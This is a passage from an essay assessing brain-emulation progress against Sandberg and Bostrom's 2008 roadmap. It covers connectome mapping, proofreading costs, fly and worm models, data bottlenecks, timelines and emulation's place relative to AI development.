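The male map adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain through an intact neck. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven ion-beam microscopes ran for 13 months and recorded 160 trillion voxels, each 8 nanometres on a side. That averages about 670,000 voxels per second per machine, nearly seven times the 2008 speed. Hayworth was on the team. Sandberg and Bostrom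 calculated that two types of block-face microscope, including the ion-beam type, would take 2,000 years to scan their block, but a fly's nervous system is less than a hundredth the size of that block.

Even this map has gaps. Berg and colleagues corrected essentially every traceable neuron, but many fine twigs remain unattached, and only 40.1% of the synaptic connections have a corrected neuron at both ends. Their synapse detector also misses about a fifth of the connections, and about a fifth of those it finds are false. These errors matter little for comparing cell types, since a fly has several cells of most types, but they would matter more for emulating one particular fly.

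### From hand tracing to proofreading

In 2008 people traced cells through the images largely by hand, at 1 to 2 hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate the male fly's nervous system would have taken 41,000 to 82,000 person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. It actually took 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

Most of that thousandfold gain came from machine learning. Sandberg and Bostrom described programs that start at a point inside a cell and follow it, using rules about how dendrites (a neuron's input branches) look. The rules usually assumed smooth cylinders and failed on other shapes. The networks that segmented the male fly also start at a point and grow outwards, but they learned which voxels belong together from examples that people had traced. Sandberg and Bostrom knew of one early program trained this way and thought it more robust. They did not predict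 how successful the approach would become, but they did note that interpreting images, rather than collecting them, seemed to be the bottleneck.

Segmentation software still mistakenly splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, and proofreaders correct these errors by hand. The McGovern Institute (2025) reports that Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues built an online system for MICrONS that let any interested scientist help, and that paid proofreaders and members of the public also helped when they used it for the fly.

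According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), a study by the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading them all would take about 100,000 person-years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Schons and Payne, 2024) gives Wellcome's cost estimate for each step.

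| Step | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, with 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning and segmenting the images | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Proofreading therefore costs at least 23 times as much as imaging. These figures may be too low for 2023 methods. Wellcome's 100,000 person-years come to about three hours per neuron, far less than 40 hours. Schons also puts the current cost of proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for a mouse brain.

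Newer estimates are far lower because they assume software will do most of the correcting. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize realistic shapes and reject joins that would produce implausible ones. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower Wellcome's estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons's essay first puts a full mouse connectome at $100 million and about five years, but later says "low hundreds of millions" for the first one. The higher figure is easier to believe because nobody has yet tried the software on a whole mouse brain. Schons multiplies the $100 million figure by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a human brain.

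### Expansion microscopy

Sandberg and Bostrom thought only electron microscopy had enough resolution to map synapses. They reviewed several ways of increasing the resolution of light microscopes but did not consider physically enlarging the brain tissue.

Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, enlarges tissue using a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. Researchers form the polymer inside the tissue, anchor the tissue's molecules to it and add water. The polymer swells evenly, pulling the molecules apart while preserving their arrangement. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can resolve.

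*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is good enough for tracing circuits. Their method, LICONN, expands tissue about 16-fold and resolves details about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. They used it to reconstruct nearly a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, only a thousandth of the MICrONS volume, and software traced the neurons much as it does in electron microscope images. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, a review from February 2025, found that every complete whole-brain connectome so far had come from electron microscopy. The later male fly connectome did too.

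Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can also distinguish colours. An electron microscope produces grey images that show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, whereas fluorescent stains can mark chosen proteins in expanded tissue. E11 Bio, a non-profit that employs the Oxford participant Todd Huffman, also uses colour to reduce proofreading. It makes each neuron produce a random combination of 18 marker proteins, which allows 2^18, or 262,144, labels. If a fibre disappears into a blurred patch and two candidates emerge, the label shows which candidate is the same fibre. Payne, writing for E11 Bio in December 2024, predicted that such methods could cut the cost of a mouse connectome 100-fold within five years. This is a developer's forecast for its own product, and it has three years left to run.

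Sandberg and Bostrom saw the need for chemical information. They praised array tomography, in which the same thin sections are stained, washed and restained to map many proteins. E11 Bio applies the same principle of repeated staining to expanded tissue.

### Inferring function from structure

Building an emulation also requires knowing what each part of the brain does, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought was the hardest thing to learn from a scan. Images give some clues. In the cortex, for example, a synapse with a thick patch of protein on its receiving side usually excites the next neuron, and one with a thin patch usually inhibits it. But silent synapses, which lack the receptors needed for normal transmission, look the same as working ones in electron micrographs. Measuring a neuron's electrical activity doesn't fully reveal what its parts do either, because different combinations of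 ion channels can produce the same activity.

Sandberg and Bostrom were too pessimistic about identifying neurotransmitters from scans. They saw little prospect of telling most of them apart by the look of the vesicles, the small packets that hold them. Machine learning has since found differences that people had missed, and FlyWire now lists a predicted main neurotransmitter for most neurons in the female fly brain. A neuron's main neurotransmitter often indicates whether its connections excite or inhibit, but not how strongly.

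In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) tested how well neural activity could be predicted from wiring alone. They modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, using a network of 45,669 simple neurons wired according to connectome data. The data did not include how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong a single synapse is, so they estimated these 734 unknown numbers by training the network to detect movement in video clips, using standard methods for artificial neural networks. They used no recordings from flies in the training. The trained models nevertheless agreed with measurements of real neurons from 26 earlier studies, and correctly predicted which cells respond to movement in a particular direction.

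This is close to the test Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in 2008, which was to recover a circuit's known function from images of it. It succeeded partly because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody can name a comparable task for most of the human cortex. It also helped that the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, so 734 numbers could describe more than 45,000 neurons. In these models, every cell of a given type shares the same values, so the models describe flies in general and contain nothing that an individual fly has learned.

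Results from the roundworm were less encouraging. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that the worm's wiring, known since 1986, predicted the responses poorly. Signals often passed between neurons with no direct connection, sometimes in less than a second.

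Part of the reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, many of these signals disappeared. Maps of synapses don't show these routes, so a model at detail level 4 or 5 built only from wiring would leave them out. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

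The two results are compatible, because the fly researchers adjusted their model until it performed a known task, while the worm researchers tested what the wiring predicts without such adjustment. Together they suggest that a connectome greatly constrains a brain's function but does not determine it. Zanichelli and colleagues still list inferring function directly from structure as unsolved, and recommend stimulating neurons in living animals to obtain the missing numbers. For a dead brain, the best hope is probably to stain the relevant molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested doing this for the receptors that silent synapses lack, and expansion microscopy may now make it practical across large volumes.

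## Emulating whole animals, the real bottleneck, and the race with AI

Sandberg and Bostrom's undated milestones include six kinds of emulation, in order of difficulty.

| Milestone | What would count | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial emulation | One neural system, such as a retina, built from a scan of a particular brain | Closest in the fly's visual system |
| Worm-like organism | An animal such as *C. elegans*, whose adults all have the same set of neurons | Simulations only |
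| Invertebrate | A snail or insect, with learning | Simulations only, without learning |
| Small mammal | A mouse or rat | Simulations with mostly inferred wiring |
| Large mammal | A higher mammal, to show how well memories and skills survive | No usable scan |
| Human | A person one can interact with | Simulations with wiring estimated from MRI |

The roadmap also includes an easier milestone, organism simulation, which models a whole animal's nervous system, body and surroundings using general data on the species instead of data from one individual. The best worm and fly models of 2026 are closer to this than to any of the six emulations.

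Sandberg and Bostrom were optimistic about simpler animals. They saw no obstacles to "attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today", and calculated that the computers of 2008 could probably run a honeybee's brain of 950,000 neurons. Several groups have since tried to emulate invertebrates, so Sandberg and Bostrom were right that it could be attempted. But they also mentioned that researchers lacked detailed electrical measurements of the neurons of the worm C. elegans, which are very small and hard to study. Many of those measurements are still missing, which remains an obstacle to a successful emulation.

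### The worm

In the 2010s, the OpenWorm collaboration combined the known wiring of *C. elegans* with models of ion channels and of the worm's body. BAAIWorm, a newer model by Chinese researchers, adds a closed loop in which the simulated worm senses a nearby chemical, its neurons respond, its muscles move the body, and the movement changes what it senses next.

Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes the behaviour of these models as "limited and often inaccurate". They show some of the worm's basic activity, so they partly meet success criterion 3. Criterion 4 requires the full range of behaviour and learning. Real worms learn to associate smells with experiences, but the synapses in BAAIWorm have fixed strengths.

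Steven Larson, who used to lead OpenWorm, said in 2021 that the project depended on other scientists' data and had no say in what they measured next. The wiring diagram lacked most of what the project needed, such as the strength of each synapse and the chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

### The fly

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the FlyWire connectome into a working model of 127,400 neurons at detail level 4. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires when that voltage reaches a threshold. Firing raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, depending on its predicted neurotransmitter, and the size of the shift is proportional to the number of synapses between them. The team took the neurons' electrical properties from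 earlier studies and left one free parameter, the size of the shift that a single synapse causes.

They tested the model mainly on feeding. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. It fired in only one of 100 runs when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

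They also compared the model's predictions with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time.

| | Proboscis segment lifted | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, which matches the 95% accuracy quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. But only 14 types had any effect, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%. The accuracy is therefore less informative than the fact that the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm, which is a very good result for a model with one free parameter.

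Some of the model's errors likely arise because every neuron in it is silent until stimulated. In real flies, activating a neuron type called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because Phantom suppresses another inhibitory neuron. In the model this does nothing, because that other neuron is already silent. The error with another type, Usnea, likely arises because the model leaves out neuropeptides, which Usnea seems to work through. The model also has no waking or sleeping activity of its own, since its neurons are silent by default, so it falls short of success criterion 3.

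In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team connected Shiu's model and the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

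1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. A few neurons that carry commands from the brain set the fly's speed and direction, or start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into movements of the joints.

The connectome therefore helps to select the behaviour but does not coordinate the legs. Eon's team used only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They describe the visual input as somewhat "decorative", since it had little effect on what the fly did.

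Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington responded within weeks by connecting a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body. After training by trial and error, this "digital sphinx" walked too. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also quotes Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus, who thinks any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and adds that Eon has not published enough detail to show that its model does better. Shiu partly agreed, saying the fly is "not a full blown copy", and would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

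Brunton's experiment shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a correct brain model. It does not undermine the 2024 feeding results, which come from a model without a body and passed a test against shuffled wiring. Eon could answer much of the criticism by running the same test on its embodied fly.

Neither fly model learns. The synapses in Shiu's model never change, and Eon lists plasticity and learning among the features "largely missing". The invertebrate milestone requires learning, so nobody has reached it. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers, which neither group did.

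Shiu's fly model comes close to meeting a looser definition of emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) requires a "minimal" emulation to include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types and realistic timing, but not learning. Shiu is a co-author and owns shares in Eon, as the paper discloses.

The male fly connectome inspired another wave of demonstrations in September 2026, including a fly brain that supposedly played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code had no full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its vision. The new connectome may still help with emulation because it includes the nerve cord, which both Shiu's and Eon's models lack. With it, researchers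 could try to coordinate the legs through the fly's own wiring.

### Mammals

Rodent models have grown quickly. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of a mouse's visual cortex, and the Blue Brain Project later published a model of part of a rat's brain, with 4.2 million neurons. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They divided each neuron into compartments, as at detail level 5.

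None of these is an emulation, because most of the wiring is inferred. Even MICrONS mapped only 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Modellers fill in the rest using statistics, such as how often one type of cell connects to another. A model built this way can reproduce typical cortical activity, but it contains nothing that a particular mouse has learned, however large or detailed the model is.

The same is true of human-scale simulations, such as the one on LineShine. Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University led an earlier one, based on MRI scans of Feng's own brain. The team compared the model's predicted scan signals with Feng's real ones and found a moderate correlation. But each point in such a scan averages tens of thousands of neurons, so the scans could not show how Feng's individual neurons were connected.

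### What held the field back

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding for scanning facilities to be the main constraints. They were right about funding, at least for mammals. MICrONS spent about $100 million on its cubic millimetre of mouse brain, mostly on the connectome. Even the much smaller map of the male fly took a decade-long partnership, according to Google Research.

Computing power has not been the obstacle so far. Schons says a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-sized brain, so faster computers would not have produced an emulated worm or fly. A simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which large clusters already have. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10 exaflops, more than four times the speed of LineShine, the fastest ranked supercomputer. Feng's simulation used 14,012 GPUs and still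 took 10 hours to simulate five minutes.

The larger problem is a lack of experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues call current models "severely data-constrained" because modellers rarely have both a wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same brain. The best recordings come from animals without complete connectomes.

| Animal | Largest share of neurons recorded at once | Connectome |
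|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | about 50% | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | about 80% | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | about 1% | Complete |
| Mouse | 1–2% | About 1 cubic millimetre |
| Human | close to 0% | About 1 cubic millimetre |

Most of these recordings are also too slow to detect individual spikes. The young zebrafish, which is not among the 2008 milestones, may soon offer the best combination of wiring and activity data.

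Sandberg and Bostrom paid little attention to recording because their plan started from a dead brain. They did list inferring function from structure among the areas that had few researchers and most needed support, but they left it out of their final diagnosis.

Brain emulation still has few researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and no more than about 5,000 including related fields. By comparison, the particle physics laboratory CERN has 2,500 staff. Zanichelli and colleagues want to attract people and money to the field, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but such a shortage would help explain the missing data. Laboratories tend to specialise in recording, scanning or modelling, and few are responsible for combining all three.

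In his 2014 model, Sandberg already treated the neuroscience as much less predictable than the scanning. He was also one of the many experts Zanichelli and colleagues consulted.

The cause of the delay affects how suddenly emulation might arrive. If computing power were the last thing missing, Sandberg and Bostrom argued, people would see emulations of increasingly complex animals and have time to prepare. If neuroscience or the interpretation of scans came last, powerful computers would already exist, and researchers might move rapidly from simple brains to complex ones. The second case now looks more likely for animals up to the size of a mouse. For humans, the cost of scanning and the need for larger computers would probably still slow progress.

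### Current timing estimates

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of an insect-sized brain could be ready in three to eight years with at least $100 million. Most of that would pay for recording and mapping 50 animals. The budget includes no figure for extra experiments on how connections grow and disappear, because Schons considers the cost too uncertain to guess. An emulation that learns, as the invertebrate milestone requires, could therefore cost more and take longer.

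For larger brains, Schons gives an optimistic estimate that assumes generous funding and no major setbacks, and a more conservative one.

| Brain | Optimistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | mid-2030s | mid-2040s to mid-2050s |
| Human | late 2040s | late 2060s to late 2090s |

These are estimates of when an emulation would exist. Even the conservative estimates for humans are earlier than 2125, the median answer in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues.

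Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon is very unlikely to manage this, since nobody has a mouse connectome and Schons expects the first to take about five years. Eon could build a mouse-sized model sooner by inferring the wiring, but that would be another simulation.

### The race with AI

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success. AI still has no agreed endpoint, but its developers can track progress on many tests. Emulation is now the field that lacks standard ways to judge success, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge. One of the first benchmarks, released in 2025, tests how well models predict the activity of more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from their earlier activity, but not whether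 a model behaves like a fish.

Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that AI might overtake emulation, and it has. Language models outperform people on many cognitive tasks, while nobody has fully emulated even a worm. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that a high-level understanding of the brain could lead to AI, but developers built these models without that understanding, by training them on huge amounts of text.

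Sandberg and Bostrom expected human-level AI to remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation. The economic case has weakened. A company that wants digital workers can already use AI, whereas a human emulation would need a supercomputer and might still run slowly. Other reasons remain, such as studying brain diseases, testing treatments and preserving a particular person.

Their prediction that AI could speed up neuroscience is already coming true. Machine learning made the fly connectomes practical, and automated proofreading may make a mouse connectome practical too. More capable AI could shorten Schons's timelines further by designing experiments and fitting models, though researchers would still have to prepare tissue, run microscopes and record from living animals.

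People disagree about whether emulation could help make advanced AI safe. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Another hope is to copy trustworthy people and have the copies oversee AI. But even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than 20 years away, and AI is advancing much faster. A copy might also be less trustworthy than the original, because small errors in how its synapses change could alter its personality, much as drugs can. Copying people is therefore a poor plan for the next few years of AI development, unless governments agree to a very long pause. Research on how brains learn could be useful sooner, since AI developers could apply it before a complete emulation exists.
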